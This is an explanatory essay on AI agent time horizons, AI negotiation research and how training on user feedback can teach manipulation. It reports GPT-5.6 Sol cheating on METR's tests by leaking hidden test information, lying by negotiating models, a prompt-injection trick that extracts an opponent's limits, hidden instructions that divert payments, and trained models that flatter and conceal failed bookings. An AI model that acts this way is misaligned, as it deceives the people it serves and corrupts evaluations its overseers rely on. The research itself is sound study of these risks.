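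By then the suite was almost too easy to measure the best models. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon, then about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and that the forecast already looked much too conservative. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do.

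METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer tasks. Such tasks are expensive to build and to time, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May, METR added a measurement of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling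 time.

The seven-month doubling time covers the years from 2019, including the slower early ones, so comparing it with the newer figure of 3.6 months doesn't show that progress has doubled in speed since the original paper. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The update is good evidence that fast growth has continued on longer tasks, though most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

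### An agent that cheated on the test

The scoring assumes that an agent that passes has done the task, but an agent can also pass by cheating, which means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

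METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The results are so far apart partly because the longest tasks in the suite take 30 hours, so any estimate of a longer horizon is an extrapolation. If β is 0.6, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours has a 36% chance of finishing a 30-hour task, and one with a horizon of 270 hours has a 79% chance. Since only a few tasks are that long, reclassifying a few attempts can raise an agent's estimated horizon from 11.3 hours to 270.

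Each treatment also measures something different. A faked result is useless to a customer who wants the work done as instructed, so for that customer a cheating attempt is a failure. But counting it as a failure could understate what Sol can do when it tries honestly, because Sol might have been able to solve the task. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, although it seems fairer.

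METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other test results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The usual rule also works only when somebody notices the cheating. METR searches for it with language models and keywords, and then several people check the suspicious runs. An agent that hid its cheating better would get a longer horizon. How much a model cheats may also depend on the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the task's instructions, so changing the wording could change the model's horizon.

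### Which results survive the criticism

Even without cheating, the number of hours depends heavily on the analysis. In its March 2026 note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR concluded that the choice of tasks matters most and often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

The shape of the logistic curve can also cause an agent's 50% horizon to fall when its record improves. Capable agents occasionally fail at trivial tasks, but the logistic formula gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting them flattens the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%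 and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

METR also removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. METR thinks those high scores are legitimate. They might suggest that the model had seen the problems in training, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. A handful of tasks can therefore add hours to a measured horizon even if the model never trained on them.

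The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are probably shorter than listed, because some rank that high only because their times were overestimated. This makes the measured horizons of the best agents too long. METR's rough correction would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%.

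Ignoring the people who failed biases the horizons in the other direction. If three people give up on a task and one finishes in two hours, two hours understates the task's length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections partly cancel out, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

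The doubling time is much more stable. It moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. To see why, suppose every human time is 2.3 times too long. A model thought to have a one-hour horizon really has a horizon of 26 minutes, and a later model thought to have a four-hour horizon really has one of an hour and 44 minutes. The later horizon is still four times the earlier one, so the number of doublings between them hasn't changed.

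This protection disappears if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose times would be unusually short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal proportional increases in human time represent equal progress. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

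Nguyen and Fithian tested the two approaches by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit, and theirs did better on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The criticism therefore changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than those for 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

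They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. This supports using the chart to compare models, but gives less reason to read "12 hours" as a statement about 12-hour tasks, because the hours may be little more than units on a general scale of software ability.

Tasks longer than 30 hours could have another flat stretch, or a steep one. Nguyen and Fithian's warning, written in October before METR's update, applies directly to the new working-week tasks, especially because most of the human times for those tasks are estimates. The evidence that the horizon is growing rapidly is much stronger than the evidence that any particular model can do a week's work.

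### Work that a program cannot mark

Outside software, the time a task takes a person can poorly predict how difficult it is for an AI. METR's researchers found little connection between the two in video-understanding tasks, and another team found the same for a broad range of paid work, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. In other fields that METR examined, time horizons also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed widely.

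Agents also do worse on METR's messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. For example, code can pass every test and still be too confusing for a colleague to use.

Workplace data suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons estimated for the same models from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

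Naam inferred those longer horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities, so they were not METR measurements. Part of the gap could also come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. An engineer who knows the company's code may need 16 minutes for something that would take METR's newcomers several hours. But it would be hard to explain the whole gap this way, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite.

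METR's November update included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

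Models have made some progress on test design. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few of these tasks to calculate a doubling time for judgement. One possible reason judgement lags is that, in reinforcement learning, a developer can automatically reward a model for code that runs, but not for choosing a research question that turns out to be worth asking.

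### People, plans and goals

Designing a test calls for judgement, but the agent doesn't need anyone's agreement to do it. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs involve working with other people. METR lists this difference among the reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

The formula doesn't predict whether the other party in a negotiation will agree. Suppose that an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6, and has to email the caterer asking for $50 a head. A person could write the email in five minutes, so the formula gives a 98% chance of success. That might be about right for producing a polite, correct email, but whether the caterer agrees depends on the caterer's costs, other bookings and opinion of the organiser.

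Measuring a time horizon for negotiation would raise problems that METR's software tasks avoid. Evaluators would have to decide whether the four days the caterer takes to reply count towards the human time. They would also have to set a pass mark, since $46 and $69 a head are both deals. And the person and the agent would have to face the same caterer in the same mood, but a caterer who has already haggled once will approach the second conversation differently.

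Results from business simulations don't settle whether models that can finish long software tasks can also finish long tasks that involve dealing with people. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that can finish tasks the length of a working week, also came first on Vending-Bench 2, but the similarly capable Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th.

The time horizon does not measure how far ahead an agent plans or whether it has lasting goals. An agent could finish a ten-hour debugging task by fixing one fault at a time, planning only a few steps ahead. An email that takes seconds to write may depend on a forecast for months ahead.

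METR gives the agent a goal with each task, and every run starts afresh and ends with a score. An agent that does what each task asks and has no further aim would have the same time horizon as one that passes the same tasks because doing well makes it more likely to be released.

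## How well do AI systems negotiate with people and for them?

A negotiation can go well by one measure and badly by another. Researchers mostly use five: the share of negotiations that end in agreement (the deal rate), the total surplus the parties create, the share of that surplus one side claims, honesty, and how the other side feels afterwards (subjective value). They measure honesty by searching the transcripts for lies. Subjective value matters if the two sides will deal again.

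An agent can score higher than another on some of these measures and lower on others. Suppose two agents each negotiate with many caterers for organisers who won't pay more than $70 a head. The caterers won't work for less than $40. The tough agent insists on $45, which 40% of the caterers accept. The friendly agent pays $58 and makes a deal with 95%.

| | Tough agent | Friendly agent |
|---|---|---|
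| Share of the surplus in completed deals | 83% | 40% |
| Deal rate | 40% | 95% |
| Organiser's average gain, counting failures as zero | $10.00 | $11.40 |
| Average surplus created for both sides | $12.00 | $28.50 |

The friendly agent earns its organisers slightly more overall, although the tough one looks better to anyone who counts only completed deals. If the tough agent got its price by inventing a quote from a rival caterer, it also does worse on honesty.

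A high deal rate can be a bad sign, because an agent should reject terms that are worse than no deal. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had language-model agents negotiate in groups of five. They counted an agreement as invalid if any agent accepted less than it would have got by refusing. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of the baseline games, but the rate of invalid agreements was 67.8%. With reasoning on, that rate fell to 14.7%, while the overall agreement rate was still 95.5%.

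### The same game, played separately

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trading game to compare AI systems with people under identical conditions. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has private values, between 10 cents and $1, for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90 cents, the first can trade a blue chip for the second's green chip, which gains the first player 30 cents and the second 40. Each player proposes three trades, and the others accept or refuse.

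The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, put them in groups of three and paid them what they gained in one of two games. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and groups of "Bayesian" agents, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, crosses out those that don't fit the trades they accept or refuse, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

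In the version of the game with three colours of chip, groups of people created 59% of the largest possible surplus and groups of GPT-4o agents created 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45%.

People and GPT-4o did about equally well, but they traded differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. It also failed to plan ahead, even in a game of nine turns, giving away chips early that it would have needed for better trades later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, even though they were often refused.

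Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so the 62% doesn't show how GPT-4o would do against people. A generous trader does well among other generous traders, but a greedy opponent could exploit it. The players also couldn't talk, and both language models date from 2024.

### What the textbook predicts and what people offer

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), an experiment at the University of Osaka, people bargained directly with an AI. The 78 participants divided 100 points in a game with up to three stages. Player 1 makes an offer, which player 2 can accept or answer with a counter-offer. If player 1 refuses the counter-offer, player 1 makes a final offer, and if player 2 refuses that, both get nothing. Each stage of delay multiplies a player's points by a discount factor, δ (delta), like γ in reinforcement learning.

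The textbook solution assumes that both players care only about their own points, and it works backwards from the end. Suppose the total is 1 and both players have the same δ. At stage three, player 1 can demand everything, because player 2's only alternative is zero. At stage two, the prospect of getting everything one stage later is worth δ to player 1, so player 2 has to offer δ and keeps 1 − δ. At stage one, the prospect of 1 − δ is worth δ(1 − δ) to player 2. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that, player 2 accepts at once, and player 1 keeps

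1 − δ(1 − δ) = 1 − δ + δ²

In Osaka, delay cost the two players different amounts, with δ₁ = 0.6 for player 1 and δ₂ = 0.4 for player 2. At stage two, player 2 has to offer 60 points and keeps 40. Seen from stage one, those 40 points are worth only 0.4 × 40 = 16. Player 1 should therefore offer 16 and keep 84:

1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

If both players had a factor of 0.6, or both had 0.4, the simpler formula would give player 1 only 76. Player 1 gets the other eight points because they are more patient than player 2.

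Each participant played ten rounds, against other people or against GPT-5.4, and took both roles. In a third condition, the points GPT-5.4 won could affect another participant's pay.

| Opponent | People's average opening offer | Share of offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with a possible human beneficiary | 38.3 | 97.6% |

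People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other. The difference is statistically clear but small, since even the offers to GPT-5.4 were more than 22 points above the textbook offer of 16. Only one participant ever offered 16, and only one offered less.

Some of this generosity may have been caution, because people do refuse low offers even when refusing leaves them worse off. GPT-5.4 nearly always opened with 40 points, which nobody can gain by refusing, because even all 100 points at stage two would be worth only 40 to player 2. Yet people refused 18 of its 130 opening offers in the second condition, and each time they then asked for a share worth less than the offer they had rejected. They gave up points to protest against an unfair split, although the other side was a machine that kept nothing. GPT-5.4 similarly turned down 20 opening offers in the same condition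 and then asked for 42 points on average, which were worth only about 17 after the delay.

The third condition is the closest to commercial use, since a company's bot bargains on the company's behalf. People who knew that somebody might benefit from the AI's points almost stopped refusing low offers, out of concern for the beneficiary, but they offered the AI no more than before.

The experiment is small, with 26 people in each condition, nearly all of them students. The players exchanged only numbers, so GPT-5.4 had no chance to persuade anyone. Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers and language models played suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those of negotiations between two people, but the models got better prices than human suppliers when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only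 structured offers.

### Business students against GPT-5

In the benchmark *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the two sides write freely to each other for up to six rounds. The researchers had GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course at a leading American business school.

In the first exercise, the students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. The same split of the caterer's $30 surplus would be about $18 to $12. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students whether or not it had a scaffold that made it track the other side's wishes and plan its tactics.

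But the students were always the sellers, and students who negotiated with each other in this study used a different case. Part of the 60.3% could therefore come from an advantage any buyer would have had in this exercise.

The second exercise was a job offer with seven issues to settle. This time the students took 53.8% of the surplus over 40 deals, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. They had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, worked in their own time, and played both roles, so the exercise can't show whether they did better because people are good at handling several issues at once or because the coaching helped. Zhu and colleagues call their results evidence of "AGI-level performance", meaning that the AI matches humans in general ability. That is a lot to conclude from two exercises. A safer conclusion is that in short written negotiations with clear scoring rules,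 GPT-5 did about as well as trained people and may have beaten them on price.

GPT-5 was also good at increasing the joint surplus. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students scored an average of 0.874 for joint surplus, and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.960. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800 and two of GPT-4.1 scored 0.805, both significantly worse than the students. With the planning scaffold, Opus 4.5's score rose to 0.903, and no model did significantly worse than the students.

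The models' honesty varied much more than their deal rates. In games between models without the scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Grok 4 about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23% when there were several issues to 50% when price was the only one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when price is the only issue, most arguments rest on claims about costs, deadlines or rival quotes that the other side can't check. A caterer's claim that anything under $60 is impossible is one example.

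Lying seems to have helped only slightly. A one-unit increase in the gap between two models' lie rates was associated with the model that lied more getting about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, the gap in lie rates between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would correspond to less than one percentage point of the surplus. This correlation could also reflect other differences between the models. Models that took a larger share of the surplus tended to have worse reputations.

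### Sixty-nine colleagues and their agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings to test how an agent's bargaining skill affects the person it represents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and no human intervened.

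Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of having an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People handed over the goods afterwards in only one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. All four markets together produced 782 deals.

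Because the same people offered the same things in every market, Anthropic could compare prices for identical items. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. On average, having Opus instead of Haiku raised the price a seller got by $2.68 and lowered the price a buyer paid by $2.45. These amounts are substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

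The two effects nearly cancel when both sides have Opus, so the benefit comes from having a better agent than the other side. Together, the two estimates imply that an item would cost $5.13 more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. Anthropic warns that the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate the effect of Opus's haggling if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

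The employees hardly seemed to notice. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and either end meant unfair to one side. The averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Satisfaction, also on a seven-point scale, was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, which could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

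This is weaker evidence than the price difference, because an average near 4 can hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, and 28 people are too few to distinguish a real preference of 60% from chance. But Anthropic showed the employees their results from all four markets before they answered, a comparison that ordinary customers don't get. Someone who sells a bike for $38 would normally never learn that a better agent could have got $65.

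Telling an agent to be tough made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. The agents followed instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

Afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at a company that makes the agents, and they had little reason to cheat.

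### When being nice pays

The instructions did matter in a much larger contest, which Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), at MIT and Johns Hopkins University, describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated with each other 180,098 times over the prices of a table and a chair, a rental contract and a job. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (pressing one's own interests firmly).

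Across all negotiations, including failed ones, warmer agents gained more for themselves and left the other side more satisfied because they reached more deals. Among completed deals in negotiations with several issues, however, warmer agents earned fewer points, while more dominant agents earned more. The organisers' tough and friendly agents differ in the same way.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the study, gives examples of the agents' instructions. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0", which did well on every measure, was told to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned by listening to get as much as it could out of the deal.

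The contest can't show that warmth caused the better results, because the researchers didn't assign it at random. People who write warm agents may also write better instructions in general. MIT Sloan quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that people who negotiate with an AI "may still need to act like a human", but this is a guess, since no people negotiated in the contest. AI agents also gave the satisfaction ratings. In a check, AI ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, so they accounted for only about a third of the variation in the human ratings.

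Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its aims, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away, and it kept this reasoning hidden from the other side. People know they should prepare like this, but few would do it that many times in a row.

### What can go wrong between a person and their agent

An agent can bargain skilfully and still get the wrong thing. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Claude had correctly inferred his taste from a short interview, but not that he had no use for a second one. Another agent, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and claimed it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. This invention was harmless among colleagues, but if an agent invents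 facts in a contract negotiation, its principal could be held responsible for them.

An agent can also reveal its principal's reservation price, which it needs to know roughly so that it can tell when to walk away. In the MIT contest, an agent called "Inject+Voss" got this information from its opponents by prompt injection, which means sending a model text disguised as an instruction for it to follow. According to MIT Sloan, Inject+Voss asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final, and promised that it would not see the answers. If the opponent then proposed anything worse than the best offer on the list, Inject+Voss replied, "How am I supposed to do that?"

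If the organiser's agent fell for this, the caterer would learn that $70 a head was acceptable and might raise the price from $50 to $70, adding $2,000 for 100 guests. The organiser could protect against this by telling the agent that the limit is $55 and making it ask before going higher, because the agent can't reveal the $70 figure if it doesn't know it. But each request for permission takes time, and a caterer with other offers may not wait.

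Inject+Voss, which gave the opposing agent a fake instruction, was one of the best agents at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction. A person would probably have ignored the instruction, so this trick adds a risk to negotiating through an agent that negotiating in person doesn't have.

Sellers can also use deception to influence an agent before any bargaining starts. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues studied this in a simulated market. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for an order. In some runs, one business put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about its competitors or hidden instructions in its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4o and two smaller open models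 were more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

A more widespread weakness, which didn't depend on dishonesty, was that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that answers fastest. Taking the first offer does the customer no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an agent that doesn't wait can't find out whether they are. The organiser's agent, for example, would never collect the $55 quote from a second caterer that lowers what the first can charge.

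Customers' total gains fell when their agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that they contacted more unsuitable ones and then accepted an early, poor offer. When the agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so the models could compare a few good options but were bad at finding them. The customers and businesses were all invented, and these models are now a year or more old, so the exact percentages matter less than the tendency to accept early offers.

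### Dealing with the same person again

Nearly all of these negotiations were single encounters that ended within minutes or after a few rounds. They test skills that any negotiation requires, such as knowing one's limit, finding trades that suit both sides and spotting a trick. An agent that lacks these skills in a short negotiation is unlikely to acquire them in one that lasts weeks. Success in a short negotiation is much weaker evidence of how an agent would do in a long one, because it may rely on tactics that can end a relationship.

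Suppose one agent keeps $20 of the $30-a-head surplus, but the caterer agrees to work with it again only 70% of the time. Another keeps $15, and the caterer returns 95% of the time. After one event, the first agent has earned $5 a head more. But its relationship with the caterer lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.70), or about 3.3 events, while the second agent's lasts 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. The first earns about $67 a head in total and the second $300. A benchmark made up of single deals would wrongly rank the first agent higher. PieArena's reputation scores point to this problem, but no model in it had to negotiate with an opponent it had already annoyed.

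Sarker and colleagues had the same five agents negotiate a series of projects. Each project had five issues to settle, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail, and it disguised its obstruction as honest bargaining. After each project, the agents scored how much they trusted each other, and they carried only these scores into the next one.

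The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations. But without guidance on how to use the scores, they didn't reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. With guidance, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. So the agents could judge whom to trust but often failed to act on that judgment. In longer negotiations, a scaffold that records a caterer's broken promise may likewise be of little use if nothing prompts the agent to act on the record.

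Agents also form impressions of each other without a scoring system. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five language-model agents played 50 consecutive games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The agents remembered earlier games and described one player, Charlie, as "subtle" 38 times, more often than any other player. They also called Charlie "straightforward" 25 times, so the reputation was stable but not very precise. A lending task in the benchmark *M3-BENCH* (2026) tests more directly whether such impressions change how agents deal with each other. A borrower and a lender meet eight times, and the borrower can default each time.

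Evidence on how people bargain repeatedly with AI is mixed. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people repeatedly received take-it-or-leave-it offers and rejected bad ones from an AI more often than similar ones from humans. In Osaka, people at first treated the two alike, but in the last five of ten rounds they accepted unfair offers from GPT-5.4 more readily than from each other, perhaps because they took a person's low offer as a deliberate insult and a machine's as simply the way it played. But the Osaka participants changed human partners every round, and GPT-5.4 kept no memory between rounds, so being generous or greedy in one round could not affect how it treated them later.

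## Can training over long interactions teach an agent to manipulate people?

In Osaka, GPT-5.4 had nothing to gain from changing how people felt about it, but an agent that deals with the same person for weeks can gain a lot. If its reward depends on what the person later says or does, it can get more reward by serving the person better or by making them easier to please. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behaviour was rewarded.

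### Ten turns of flattery

Suppose the organiser of the reading is writing an opening speech, shows each draft to an AI assistant and rates every reply from 0 to 1. An honest comment earns 0.6 every time. The first flattering reply earns only 0.5, because the organiser was hoping for criticism, but it makes the organiser want praise, so every later one earns 0.9.

| Turns counted | Total for honesty | Total for flattery |
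|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

An assistant that looks only one turn ahead is honest, while one that looks ten turns ahead flatters. In a conversation with no fixed end, flattery wins if

0.5 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ) > 0.6/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 0.5 + 0.4γ > 0.6, so flattery wins whenever γ is above 0.25. The assistant doesn't have to be very far-sighted. Whether the speech gets any better makes no difference to the calculation, because the reward depends only on the ratings.

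Many people dislike flattery. Suppose that only 2% of users develop a taste for it and the other 98% rate it 0.3 every time. An assistant that flatters everybody then averages 3.1 over ten turns, about half of what an honest one averages. But an assistant that can tell the two groups apart and flatters only the 2% averages 6.05. Training still favours this selective flattery, even though it beats honesty by less than 1% and a company watching average ratings would hardly notice the difference.

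### An incentive that stays hidden until training changes

Recommendation systems raised this problem before chatbots did. If a system that recommends articles is scored on how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by learning what its users like or by showing them articles that make their tastes more predictable. The second is an example of what *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) calls auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives.

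Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it didn't exist. A recommender rewarded in training only for the next click has no reason to accept a worse prediction today for a more predictable user tomorrow, so its incentive to change users usually stays hidden. They showed that changing the learning algorithm can reveal the incentive, using meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts the learners according to how well they perform.

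A company could create such an outer process by accident. Suppose it trains several versions of the speech assistant, each to maximise only the next rating, and then keeps the version with the best ratings over a month. Some versions will happen to flatter more than others. The monthly comparison favours them, although training never rewarded any version for effects beyond the next reply.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before anyone releases it. They trained a model on records of how simulated users had reacted to earlier recommendations, then used its predictions to penalise a new recommender for shifting preferences outside a range considered safe. Designers have to choose that range, and could base it on how preferences would have drifted without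 the recommender. In the simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

### Which version of a person should count?

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's current preferences, which the AI's actions can change. The same event can then be good under one set of preferences and bad under another.

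In the example of the organiser's speech, neither the organiser's earlier preferences nor the later ones separate flattery from useful training. Before the flattery starts, the organiser wants criticism and would object to a month of empty praise, but afterwards the organiser enjoys the praise and is happy with the assistant. This suggests that the earlier preferences should count. But if the assistant instead put the organiser through a demanding course in public speaking, the organiser would resent it at first and be grateful later. A rule based on the earlier preferences would forbid both the flattery and the course, and a rule based on the later ones would allow both.

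Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment doesn't help either, because flattery reached 8.6 that way. An assistant that avoided influencing anyone couldn't teach anything. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for an AI to be aligned with someone whose preferences change. Each either could permit undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical, though they didn't prove that every possible definition must fail.

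### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models learn to manipulate people when training rewards them for users' approval. A language model simulated the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers used the best- and worst-rated conversations to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to repeat popular replies more often and unpopular ones less often. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

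They did this in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as to take drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket, with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the failure | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
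| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

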